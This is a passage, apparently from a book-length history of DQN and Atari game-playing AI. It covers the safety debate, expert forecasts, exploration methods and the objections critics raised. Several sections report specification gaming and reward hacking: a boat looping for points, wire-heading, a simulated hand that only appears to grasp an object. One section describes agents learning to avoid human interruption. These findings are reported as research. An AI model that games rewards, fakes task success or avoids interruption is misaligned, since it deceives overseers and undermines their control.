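The program's habit of keeping its submarine near the surface in *Seaquest* is a weaker example of the problem Russell and Bostrom describe, because it was poor play by the program's own measure. Their argument concerns a system that does very well by its own measure and badly by ours. In most Atari games, a high score comes from good play, as with the tunnel in *Breakout*, so DQN had few chances to go wrong in this way.

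OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded, published a clearer example in December 2016. Its researchers trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could steer the boat in circles and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

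Russell also raised *wire-heading*, in which a machine tampers with the mechanism that produces its reward. He said it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN could never change its goal of maximising the score, but much harder to prove that a machine able to reach the reward mechanism would leave it alone. Such a machine could in principle open the console and alter whatever puts the score on the screen. DQN had no robot arm, and its 18 actions all took place inside the game, so it could not touch the program that calculated the reward. It therefore only illustrates the problem and offers no evidence about it.

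Russell's proposed remedy was *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and works out what reward would explain it. For example, a household robot that sees its owner get up, make coffee and then look happy should conclude that the owner values coffee in the morning.

### Researchers who thought the alarm premature

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in March 2015, at a conference held by the chip maker Nvidia. He said that a race of killer robots might appear in the far future, but that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. His argument was about timing. Overpopulation on Mars could one day be a serious problem, but there was no point in working on it before anybody had landed, and he thought the same of evil AI.

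Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, told *Popular Science* in January 2015 that most people who asked what would stop a superintelligent AI from removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers, or even computer scientists. This was true of Musk and Bostrom, but Russell was an AI researcher.

At the NIPS machine learning conference in December 2016, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Learning without labels or rewards was the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was only the cherry on top, because occasional rewards carry very little information. This applies to DQN, which received a reward of zero after most of its decisions. The lack of information helps explain why DQN needed so much play, and it counts against treating Atari scores as a sign that general intelligence was near.

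A survey from the following year gives some idea of how many researchers shared these views. In May and June 2016, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at the NIPS and ICML machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, or 21%, replied. Some were shown an extract from Russell's argument about highly advanced AI and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. Of these, 70% agreed with Russell that it did, calling the problem at least moderately important, while 11% thought it was not a real problem. But 63% thought, like Ng, that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

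### The Atari questions in the 2016 survey

Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, putting each question to a small random group. They counted a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Two of the milestones concerned Atari and one computer games in general.

| Milestone | Replies | Median forecast | Falls due |
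|---|---|---|---|
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 38 | 8.8 years | early 2025 |
| Outperform novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge | 33 | 6.6 years | early 2023 |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a novice after less than 10 minutes of play | 44 | 12.4 years | late 2028 |

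The medians are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance, and the dates are derived from them. The questions used DQN as the reference point, and respondents were told that it beat professional testers on 47% of games but had needed hundreds of hours of play.

The milestone for all Atari games arrived early, on the most natural reading. In March 2020 DeepMind announced that Agent57, a distant descendant of DQN, had beaten the human baseline in all 57 games of the usual test set. A day later, Grace (2020) argued in *Atari early* that this probably met the milestone. Her two main doubts were that the testers were probably not top players, since higher scores were easy to find online, and that Agent57 had played only 57 of the hundreds of Atari 2600 games. She thought the second doubt mattered little, because Bellemare's group had drawn most of the 57 at random, so a method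 that mastered them would probably master the others. Both points seem right, as the survey asked about professional testers, not champions.

DeepMind announced Agent57 less than four years after the survey. In the raw answers, the median respondent gave the milestone a 10% chance by 2021 and an even chance by 2026, though Grace warns that only about 20 people answered each version of the question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) also counts the milestone as met in March 2020. It combines the 2016 answers by a method less sensitive to extreme replies, which moves the even chance to late 2033. The same few dozen answers therefore put the even chance in 2025, 2026 or 2033, depending on how they are combined, and Agent57 came before all three dates.

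Not everyone counts Agent57 as having reached an Atari milestone. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), a post by a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, marks both Atari milestones as not reached by February 2023, though it notes that its judgements are somewhat subjective. Over all 32 milestones, it gives the experts a Brier score of 0.21, where 0 is perfect and guessing 50% on every question would score 0.25. It concludes that AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. Counting Agent57 would weaken its conclusion about games.

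The forecast date for the 20-minute milestone, by contrast, passed in early 2023 with the task still seen as out of reach. That autumn, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked a much larger sample about it again for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents gave it at least an even chance of becoming feasible within the next ten years. The paper lists it among the tasks that would take substantial progress in *sample efficiency* (learning from less experience).

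Later research shows how demanding the twenty-minute limit is. Twenty minutes is 72,000 frames, or 18,000 decisions at DQN's rate. Researchers who study learning from little play mostly use a looser test called Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 decisions, or nearly two hours of play, on each of 26 games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) compares eight programs on this test, and their median scores range from 13% to 58% of the human tester's level. Some programs outside that comparison do better. EfficientZero, which looks ahead using a model of the game that it learns itself, passed 100% in 2021, but it also used all 100,000 decisions. These results don't quite settle the question, because the milestone refers to novices, who score far less than a tester. In *Seaquest*, the beginner in Bellemare's study scored less than 1% of what DeepMind's tester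 did.

The survey respondents expected programs to learn half the games with little practice before any program mastered all of them with extensive practice, but they had the order wrong. Scores rose sooner than they expected, and the amount of practice programs needed fell more slowly. Readers of Musk and Brundage could have taken the first trend as support for fast progress, and readers of Ng and LeCun could have taken the second as support for slower progress.

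### Interruptible agents and learning from human preferences

In June 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which the press reported as a "big red button" for AI. The paper is mathematical and has no Atari experiments, but its main result covers Q-learning, the learning rule DQN is based on.

Orseau and Armstrong imagine a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more valuable job of going out to fetch more. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot outside and carry it in. Suppose sorting earns 1, fetching earns 1.5, and it rains half the time. If the robot counts interrupted trips as earning nothing, fetching earns 0.75 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. In a worse case, a robot might learn to avoid the person who stops it. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learner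 that ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it.

Q-learning does this already under certain conditions, because its target uses the value of the *best* next action. If a person steps in while the robot is outside, the target for "go outside" still uses the value of fetching a box, so the interruption does not lower it. SARSA uses the action that actually follows, so it learns to avoid interruptions, although Orseau and Armstrong show how to modify it so that it doesn't. The proof assumes, among other things, that the program keeps trying every action in every state. DQN meets neither this condition nor the others needed for Q-learning to settle on correct values, so the proof applies to its learning rule but not to the program that played Atari.

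DeepMind returned to the off switch in December 2017 with experiments in very simple two-dimensional grid games. *Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break* (Meyer, 2017) lists the aims as turning off an AI that becomes dangerous, preventing unintended side effects, and making sure that a program can adapt when conditions differ from those in training. The grids suited this work better than Atari games because in most of them the designers kept a separate measure of what they wanted, which the program never received, so they could see when it earned a high reward by behaving badly.

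In June 2017, Paul Christiano of OpenAI and five colleagues, including Shane Legg of DeepMind, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They used Atari games to test whether a program could learn to play from people's opinions of its play, without access to the score. The games were the same seven as in the 2013 DQN paper, with the on-screen score covered up.

The method runs three processes at once. The program plays the game and learns to maximise a *predicted* reward, which a second neural network calculates. Meanwhile a person watches pairs of short clips of its play, less than two seconds each, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The second network then learns to predict rewards that fit those judgements. If $\hat{r}(A)$ is the total reward it predicts over clip A, the model assumes that the person will prefer A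 to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat{r}(A)}}{e^{\hat{r}(A)} + e^{\hat{r}(B)}}$$

If the predicted totals are 2 and 1, the person should prefer the first clip about 73% of the time. If people keep preferring the second clip, training raises its predicted reward and lowers the first clip's. Christiano and colleagues trained several such predictors and mostly asked people about the pairs on which the predictions differed most, since those answers would be the most informative.

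Each Atari game took 5,500 human comparisons, or about five hours of a contractor's time. The clips compared made up about 0.5 per cent of the 50 million decisions in a training run. As baselines, the team also trained programs on the real score, and on artificial comparisons that always favoured the clip with more points.

Programs trained on artificial comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the real score in *Beam Rider* and *Pong*, and caught up more slowly in *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert*. In *Breakout* they scored about 20, or 50 with more comparisons, while DQN had averaged 401. Training on human judgements mostly worked about as well as training on artificial ones, or slightly worse. In *Q\*bert* the program trained on human judgements never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In *Enduro*, a racing game, human judgements worked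 better than the real score, because random driving seldom overtakes a car and so earns nothing, while the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The team also taught a program to drive level with the other cars in *Enduro*, which the game's score does not reward.

Learning from human comparisons partly answers Russell's worry, because a person can convey a goal without writing it down as a score. But the program then maximises the predictor's estimate of what the person likes, which can also be wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the *Pong* program sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. In another task, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

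DeepMind and OpenAI researchers followed this up in November 2018 with *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*. They added recordings of human play and used a learner based on DQN. In seven of nine games it beat a program that only imitated the recordings, and in two it exceeded human level without using the score. They also reported cases of *reward hacking*, in which the program got high predicted rewards without playing well. Developers of large language models now routinely train chatbots on human comparisons to shape their answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

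## Montezuma's Revenge and the games DQN could not learn, 2015 to 2020

Christiano's team replaced the game score because a score can be a poor guide to what people want. The problem in *Montezuma's Revenge* is more basic, because the score stays at zero for so long that a program starting with random moves has nothing to learn from. The game ranked last of the 49 in the *Nature* article, with a DQN score of zero. Five years later, a descendant of DQN beat the human baseline in all 57 games of the usual set, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. In between, researchers tried several different remedies, most of which gave the program help that DQN had not had.

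### The first room

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves a small figure through a labyrinth of three levels, each with 24 rooms full of traps. To earn the first points, the figure has to climb down two ladders, cross the screen using a suspended platform, jump over a monster and climb another ladder to a key worth 100 points (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016, *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*). Then it has to go back almost to where it started, where the key opens one of two doors. A fatal mistake loses the player one of five lives and puts the figure back in the same room, but the score does not fall.

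DQN's reward is zero after every move until the figure touches the key, so the training target is just the network's own estimate for the next screen, reduced by 1%. When the figure dies, the target is exactly zero, because the 2015 DQN treated a lost life as the end of the game. Training therefore pulls all the estimates towards zero. Once they reach zero, the target and the error are also zero, and the weights stop changing. Experience replay doesn't help when the memory holds a million moments of play in which the score never changed.

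So the program depends on luck to find the key. Suppose that reaching it took 20 exact choices in a row among 18 actions. The number of possible sequences is

$$18^{20} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{25}$$

and random play would hit on the right one about once in $10^{25}$ tries. DQN made 50 million decisions in each game. Even if every one of them had begun a fresh attempt, its chance of ever reaching the key would have been about one in 250 quadrillion.

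The real odds are much better than that, because many routes lead to the key, several of the 18 actions often have the same effect, and a few wasted moves do no harm. The best linear learner in the 2012 ALE tests averaged 10.7 points, or roughly one key every ten games. DQN did worse, averaging 0.02 points, or one key in about 5,000 games, when Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues ran it again as a baseline in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). The network learns very little from a key it finds so rarely. The 2015 DQN drew each record from its memory about eight times before deleting it, and each draw passed the value of the key back by at most one move.

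Hosu and Rebedea point out that the game also never punishes standing still. In *Breakout* or *Pong*, a program that does nothing soon loses the ball and learns that doing nothing is bad. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it can stand on the starting platform and fill its memory with useless records. Even people who have never seen the game explore differently. Their successive moves are related, and on a ladder they press only up and down because they know what ladders are for.

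### Finding the points and planning for them

DeepMind's article was the first to single out *Montezuma's Revenge* as a failure of DQN. Mnih and colleagues wrote that games demanding "more temporally extended planning strategies" remained a major challenge for every existing agent, and gave it as their only example. Hassabis gave reporters the same explanation and put *Ms. Pac-Man* in the same class. Russell thought that the program lacked larger actions, such as "unlock the door", to plan with. Hosu and Rebedea blamed DQN's use of random moves to explore. They considered the problem of infrequent rewards closely related to general intelligence, since rewards are infrequent in most real-life situations too.

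If the program could not plan, a better way of finding rewards would not help it much. But if it only lacked rewards to learn from, it might do well once it found some, even while choosing one joystick move at a time.

*Ms. Pac-Man* and *Montezuma's Revenge* are hard in different ways. The maze in *Ms. Pac-Man* is full of pellets, so DQN had plenty to learn from, yet its score was only 13% of the way from random play to the tester's. A good player has to choose a route that clears the maze while several ghosts close in, and reward clipping also taught DQN to undervalue eating the ghosts. Bellemare and colleagues do class *Ms. Pac-Man* as hard to explore, in a subgroup of games with frequent rewards, so the two kinds of difficulty overlap. But the distinction still matters, because a bonus for exploring, described below, did little for *Ms. Pac-Man* in their tests. It raised one program's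 score from 2,163 to 2,381, which was less than plain DQN scored.

Bellemare and colleagues list *Skiing* among the games that are easy to explore, but its scoring makes it hard to learn. The game gives a reward only at the end, based on the time taken plus a five-second penalty for each missed gate. A program that misses the third gate is penalized much later, and has to work out which of its earlier moves was the mistake. This problem is called *long-term credit assignment*. DeepMind's announcement *Agent57*, by Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020), names four games in which all earlier deep reinforcement learning agents had consistently failed. *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!* need a lot of exploration, while *Skiing* and *Solaris* need credit assignment over long stretches of play.

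### Starting from a person's saved games

Hosu and Rebedea tried a direct remedy, starting the program closer to the points. They saved 100 *checkpoints*, copies of the console's memory at various moments while a person played. Whenever a training game ended, the emulator loaded one of these checkpoints at random instead of going back to the beginning. Some were close enough to a key or a jewel for random moves to reach it, and the values learned there could then spread back to earlier positions. Otherwise the program was almost exactly the 2015 DQN, trained for 50 million frames. They cut each training game off after 30 seconds so that the program's memory would not fill up with records of the figure standing still.

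They tested the program from 100 other checkpoints, also taken from human play. It averaged 379 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random moves from the same positions averaged 177. In *Private Eye*, a detective game with similarly rare rewards, it scored 1,264 and random moves scored −41. The *Montezuma's Revenge* averages can't be compared with DQN's zero, because a player who starts next to a jewel may pick it up by accident, as the random player's 177 points show. The program learned to fetch the key in the first room but not to avoid monsters, since losing a life costs no points and Hosu and Rebedea, unlike DeepMind, did not signal lost lives to the program.

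Researchers also gave the program a second replay memory holding five and a half hours of human play, and drew half of every minibatch from it. The program scored only 218. The score rarely goes up even in human play, so most of the records still had a reward of zero.

Hosu and Rebedea expected the objection that the checkpoints were a "deus ex-machina", and answered that starting points do not explain the game to the program. That is true, but the starting points put the program within reach of rewards, which DQN could not do by itself. The experiment shows that DQN's learning rule can pick up skills in *Montezuma's Revenge* from such positions, but not how a program could get to them unaided.

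### Rewards for rarely seen screens

Bellemare and colleagues, all at DeepMind, rewarded the program for reaching new places. In a small problem, a program can count its visits to each state and receive a small bonus for reaching rarely visited ones. This fails on Atari games because the exact same screen rarely recurs, so nearly every count would be zero. The researchers therefore replaced the count with an estimate, the *pseudo-count*, which treats similar screens as partly the same.

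The estimate comes from a model that predicts how likely each screen is, given all the screens so far. The model works on a shrunken image of 42 × 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, and predicts each pixel from a few of its neighbours. Let $\rho$ be the probability that it gives a screen, and $\rho'$ the probability that it would give the same screen after seeing it once more. The pseudo-count is

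$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If the model has seen 100 screens, and this one once, a model that simply counted would have $\rho$ = 1/100 and $\rho'$ = 2/101, and the formula gives 1, as it should. A familiar screen changes the model very little, so the bottom of the fraction is tiny and the pseudo-count is large. The bonus for each move is

$$0.05 \times (\hat{N} + 0.01)^{-1/2}$$

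A completely new screen therefore earns 0.5, one with a pseudo-count of 1 earns 0.05, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 earns 0.005. Training with clipped rewards counts any gain in the score as 1, so the program gets a substantial reward for entering a new room, but that reward shrinks as the room becomes familiar.

Bellemare and colleagues checked the estimate in *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count was almost zero when the chicken first reached the far side, and it grew in proportion to the real number of crossings. It was a fraction of the true count, but this hardly matters for a bonus that only has to be larger for rare screens than for common ones.

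They then added the bonus to Double DQN. After 50 million frames, a quarter of DQN's training in 2015, the program had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level with the bonus and two without it. With the bonus, its average score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames. The later score is 79% of the tester's score in the *Nature* article, just above DeepMind's bar for human level. One run consistently reached 6,600.

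The program was not trained on human play, and the researchers read the console's memory only to draw their maps of the rooms. Besides adding the bonus, they mixed the usual Q-learning target with the total reward that the program went on to collect, which passes the value of a distant key back in one step instead of hundreds. Without this mixture, the program still explored much more than plain Double DQN, but its value estimates soon got worse, and so did its play.

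The bonus also lowered scores in some games. Bellemare and colleagues added it to A3C, a method in which several copies of the program play at once and train a rule for choosing actions alongside the value estimates. Across 60 games, the number in which the program did less than 50% better than random play fell from 15 to 10. But the score in *H.E.R.O.* dropped from 32,613 to 15,077, and in *Up and Down* from 34,363 to 8,706. In *Montezuma's Revenge* this version averaged 143 points when a lost life counted as the end of a game, and 1,127 when it did not. Bellemare and colleagues call the comparison anecdotal, but it suggests that DeepMind's 2015 rule of treating a lost life as the end of a game, which was meant to help, hurt performance in a game where DQN scored nothing.

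### Rewards for what a network cannot yet predict

The model of screens was awkward to maintain. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, replaced it with a neural network. They note that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time. According to Puigdomènech and colleagues, the speed matters in practice because the program must be able to leave the first room reliably by the time the room becomes familiar and no longer gives a bonus, or it will have no reward left to follow.

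OpenAI researchers introduced a simpler measure of novelty in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). A neural network with random weights, which is never trained, turns each screen into a fixed list of arbitrary numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the same screen, and its error is the bonus. The error is small on screens the program has seen often, because the second network has been trained on them, and large in a new room. Earlier methods rewarded a program for failing to predict what would happen next, which can trap it in front of anything random. The fixed network's output depends only on the current screen, so chance events in the game do not make it unpredictable in the same way.

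The program averaged 8,152 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with the usual figure of 4,753 for an average human, and it occasionally finished the first level. Burda and colleagues believed it was the first method to beat average human performance in the game without demonstrations or access to the game's underlying state. Several other methods had already done well by learning from human play, including from YouTube videos.

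*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that count-based exploration is still not the dominant approach in practice. It proposes another way to estimate counts and compares it with random network distillation on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Go-Explore and the quarrel over resetting

A novelty bonus disappears once the program has collected it, so a program that leaves a promising place before it has finished exploring there may have no incentive to go back. Even if it tries to return, its random moves along the way may kill it. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) dealt with both problems by having the program first return to a promising place without exploring, then explore from there. Joel Lehman, a coauthor, had earlier worked on the networks that Hausknecht's group evolved to play Atari games.

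*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020), which applies Go-Explore to a different problem, describes how it works. The search keeps a pool of *cells*, each representing a group of similar situations, along with the moves that led to them. It picks a cell, returns to it exactly, and explores from there. It adds any new cell it reaches to the pool, and replaces the entry for a known cell if it gets there with a better score or by a shorter route. This phase doesn't require training a neural network. Once the search has found a good run, a second phase trains a network to imitate it and to cope with small variations.

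Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* when the researchers made its cells from a coarse, shrunken version of the screen. The average rose above 650,000 when they defined the cells by facts about the game, such as the character's position, its room and the keys it held.

Go-Explore can return to a cell exactly because the emulator can restore a saved state or replay the same moves with the same result. Neither DQN nor Burda's program had this advantage. Many researchers felt that using it changed the problem rather than solving it, since a robot that drops a cup cannot reload the moment before. Puigdomènech Badia, who led DeepMind's work on Agent57, and his co-authors later listed Go-Explore among the methods that use hand-made features, knowledge of the game or privileged training "to side-step the exploration problem".

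Their defence was that people often train programs in simulators, which can be reset, and that only the finished program has to handle surprises. This seems right for tasks that have a good simulator. The search phase alone produces a memorised sequence of moves, much like the ones that networks evolved on random noise had found in *Space Invaders*, and this would be weak evidence of skill. Only the second phase produces a program that can play the game. But the 43,000 points don't show how a program could explore a world that it cannot rewind, which most people thought *Montezuma's Revenge* tested. In 2021 the same researchers published a version in *Nature* in which a network learns to travel back to a chosen cell by playing, instead of resetting the simulator. So a program can return first and then explore without the reset, though the reset lets it do so with much less computation.

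### Agent57

DeepMind designed Agent57, announced in March 2020, to do well in all 57 games with one method and one group of settings. Its researchers had grown dissatisfied with average scores. The accompanying paper, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), compares two imaginary agents. One scores 500% of the human level on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on eight, while the other scores 150% on all twenty. The first agent has the higher mean and median despite its eight failures. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model of the game, was a real example. The paper reports that it reached 27,469% in *Beam Rider* but did no better than random play in *Venture*.

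Agent57 descends from DQN through a program called Never Give Up, which combined two novelty bonuses. The first comes from comparing the current screen with a memory of the current game, and it fades as the game goes on. The second is the prediction error of random network distillation, which fades over the whole of training. The program multiplies the two, so a screen that is new in the current game earns up to five times as much if it has also been rare in all earlier games. Never Give Up was the first program to score any points in *Pitfall!* without built-in knowledge of the game, but it did badly in some easy games and played *Surround* no better than chance.

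Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues reproduced this trouble in a toy room of 15 × 15 squares with one coin in it. Touching the coin earns a point and ends the game. A program that wants points should walk straight to the coin, while one that wants novelty should avoid the coin and keep visiting new squares. A single network that has to learn both values gets neither right when the novelty bonus is large. *Surround* is similar, because winning a round sends the player back to the start. Agent57 therefore uses two networks, one for the game's points and one for novelty, and adds them:

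$$Q = Q^{\text{points}} + \beta\, Q^{\text{novelty}}$$

The weight $\beta$ runs from 0 to 0.3 over 32 settings, and each setting has its own discount, between 0.99 and 0.9999. At 15 decisions a second, those discounts correspond to looking ahead about seven seconds and eleven minutes. Before each game, a simple selection rule picks one of the 32 settings, favouring those that have recently brought high scores but still trying the others.

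Choosing the right discount solved *Skiing*. DQN used a discount of 0.99 for every game, so a penalty at the end of a ski run had almost no effect on its decisions at the top of the slope. R2D2, a DeepMind program that came before Agent57, could beat the human score at *Skiing* with a discount of 0.9999, but that setting made it unstable over the full set of games. Agent57 quickly settled on a high discount for *Skiing* and chose others elsewhere. In several games it first sought novelty with a short horizon, then switched to seeking points with a long horizon.

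Agent57 scored above the human baseline in all 57 games. R2D2 had done so in 52 and MuZero in 51. Agent57's average in *Montezuma's Revenge* was about 9,400, not far above that of Burda's program and well below Go-Explore's. The test conditions were fairly favorable, since DeepMind did not use sticky actions and reported the best score the program reached at any point in training, averaged over six runs.

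### What the remedy cost

Agent57 passed the human baseline in 51 games within 5 billion frames per game, or about two years and eight months of continuous play. The hard exploration games took longer, and *Skiing* came last, after 78 billion frames. At 60 frames a second, that is 41 years of play, compared with 38 days for DQN. DeepMind ran 256 copies of each game in parallel to collect the frames faster. Puigdomènech and colleagues acknowledge that it "takes a lot of computation and time".

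Much of this was due to inefficiency rather than the difficulty of the problem. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents a later program, MEME, that cut the 78 billion frames 200-fold to about 390 million, or some eleven weeks of play. Agent57 was also slow to improve at first. In the paper's table of scores, it reached 2,057 in *Beam Rider* after a billion frames, less than a third of what DQN had scored in 2015 with a fifth of the play. MEME scored 68,535 after 200 million frames, the same amount of play as DQN.

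On this evidence, DQN scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge* because of its exploration method, not because the game can't be learned from pixels and points. The clearest case is the 2016 program, which had no planner and no larger actions of the kind Russell described. It chose single joystick moves from a DQN-style network, yet it got through 15 rooms with a novelty bonus and a better way of passing rewards back to earlier moves. The article in *Nature* was therefore probably wrong to attribute its worst result to a lack of planning. That explanation fits *Skiing* better, though there too a longer horizon was enough, without a search through future moves.

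Frame counts also leave out the assumptions built into an agent. A novelty bonus assumes that unfamiliar places are worth visiting, just as reward clipping assumes that frequent points are good. The first assumption holds in *Montezuma's Revenge* because its designers put treasure in rooms further on. Puigdomènech and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to cross a busy city but could collect endless novelty by standing still and watching the traffic. Never Give Up avoids this by measuring novelty only in features that the agent can affect, another component that DQN lacked. A person in the first room doesn't need a novelty bonus, because they recognise the key and the two closed doors.

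## Data, simple rivals and brittle skill: the objections from 2014 to 2026

People learn a new game quickly partly because they recognise much of it, such as the key and doors in *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN recognised nothing at first and needed weeks of play even for the games it learned well. Critics objected to this from 2016 onwards. Other researchers showed that much simpler programs could rival DQN, that testing rules affected its scores, and that programs of its kind often failed after slight changes to a game. Some of these studies tested DQN itself, but several tested later programs, so their results apply to DQN only by inference.

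### Frostbite and the hours of practice

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman used the 1983 game *Frostbite* to compare how DQN and people learn. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, and has to finish it and get inside before time runs out while avoiding birds, bears and the water. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing.

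DeepMind's tester practised *Frostbite* for about two hours and averaged 4,335 points. The 2015 DQN trained for about 924 hours and scored less than 10% of that. Later versions of DQN did far better with the same amount of play. One reached 83% of the tester's score by choosing more selectively which stored records to learn from, and another reached 96% by also changing the network's design. But they learned slowly. After two hours, the tester's practice time, the first was below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play. It reached only 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours.

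The 83% came from the method in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015), which draws a record from the replay memory more often if the network's last prediction for it was badly wrong. In one version, the chance is proportional to the size of the error raised to the power 0.6, so a record with four times the error is drawn about 2.3 times as often. This overweights surprising moments, so the program makes smaller corrections for the records it draws most. The method beat DQN's equal-chance sampling in 42 of 57 games. Better engineering could therefore remove some of DQN's 924 hours without giving the program any knowledge of objects such as igloos.

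Two of the four cognitive scientists also played the game. After watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube, Ullman scored 3,520 points about five minutes into his practice and 7,810 after fifteen. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after about five minutes and 6,710 within twenty. This very small experiment compares single games by two people with the tester's average over many games, and neither DQN nor the tester had watched an expert first. Still, the gap between fifteen minutes and several hundred hours is too large to depend on these differences.

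Lake and colleagues thought that people learn faster than DQN because they build a rough model of the game early on, covering what the objects are, how they move and what the player is supposed to do. The model also lets people pursue other goals. Someone who understands *Frostbite* can try to get as close as possible to 300 points without going over, finish each level at the last possible moment, or beat a friend by a margin small enough not to embarrass them. DQN has to train again for a new goal because its Q-values combine how the game works with how many points each event brings, so changing the goal makes them wrong.

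One reviewer of the paper objected that DQN and people were not solving the same task. A person comes to *Frostbite* after years of dealing with moving objects, dangers and other games, while DQN starts with random weights. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point. "People never start completely from scratch," they wrote, so machines that learn like people would also have to bring knowledge to a new problem.

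Both sides accept the same facts but differ over what the comparison should measure. Comparing Q-learning with an adult who has been learning for decades is unfair if the aim is to judge it as a learning rule. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence also has the agent enter each environment with an empty history. But DeepMind itself compared DQN with a human tester, and a reader told that the program plays at human level will probably assume that it learns in roughly human time. The choice of game also favoured the critics, since *Frostbite* was one of the five games in which DQN did worst against the tester.

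Later programs closed much of the gap in practice time without human knowledge of the games. EfficientZero, by Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*), passed the tester's level on the median game of the Atari 100k test with one five-hundredth of DQN's play. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, presented BBF, a descendant of DQN that does not search through possible moves as EfficientZero does. It has a much larger network, makes many more updates per move played, and periodically resets part of its weights. BBF reached human level on the average of the middle half of its results, but its median fell a little short.

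These programs need less play because they use more computation, and reaching human level in two hours is still far from routine. None of the eight programs compared in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* in 2025 came near human level on the median game. The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues has a milestone closer to what Lake's group had in mind, beating novices after 20 minutes, and cites the *Frostbite* paper beside it. A program that matches a tester after two hours may still play very badly in the first few minutes, when a person has already grasped the basics.

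### A planner and a list of features

Other researchers tested how much of DQN's success came from deep learning, first in 2014, before the *Nature* article appeared. *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, by Guo, Singh and colleagues, started from UCT, a search method that Bellemare's group had already run on Atari. Before each move, UCT plays out thousands of possible continuations in the emulator, favouring moves that have scored well so far or that it has rarely tried. It then picks the move with the best average result. Guo's group mostly used 10,000 continuations of up to 300 steps each.

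The planner outscored the 2013 DQN in all seven games, though only by one point in *Pong*. It isn't a comparable player, because it has to read and restore the console's memory and takes seconds to choose each move. Guo and colleagues used it as a teacher. They had it play each game 800 times, which took a few days on one computer, and trained a network to choose the planner's move for each screen. The network had the same layers as the 2013 DQN and took the same small grey images as input. It chose a move in a ten-thousandth of a second, without consulting the emulator.

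A network that learns only from the planner's games can play badly after a mistake, because it reaches positions that the planner would have avoided. In a second version, the group therefore let the half-trained network play and trained it on the moves the planner would have made in the positions that came up. This raised the score in four games and left it about the same in the other three. The final network beat the 2013 DQN in every game but *Pong*, where both were nearly perfect, and in *Q\*bert* it scored almost seven times as much. It also copied the planner's faults. In *Seaquest*, a player can earn a large bonus by bringing six divers to the surface, but this takes longer than the planner looked ahead, so neither the planner nor the network pursued the bonus.

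The other rival was a linear learner, the kind of program that DQN had easily beaten in 2013. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, identified the assumptions DeepMind had built into DQN's design and added them one at a time to a linear learner's features.

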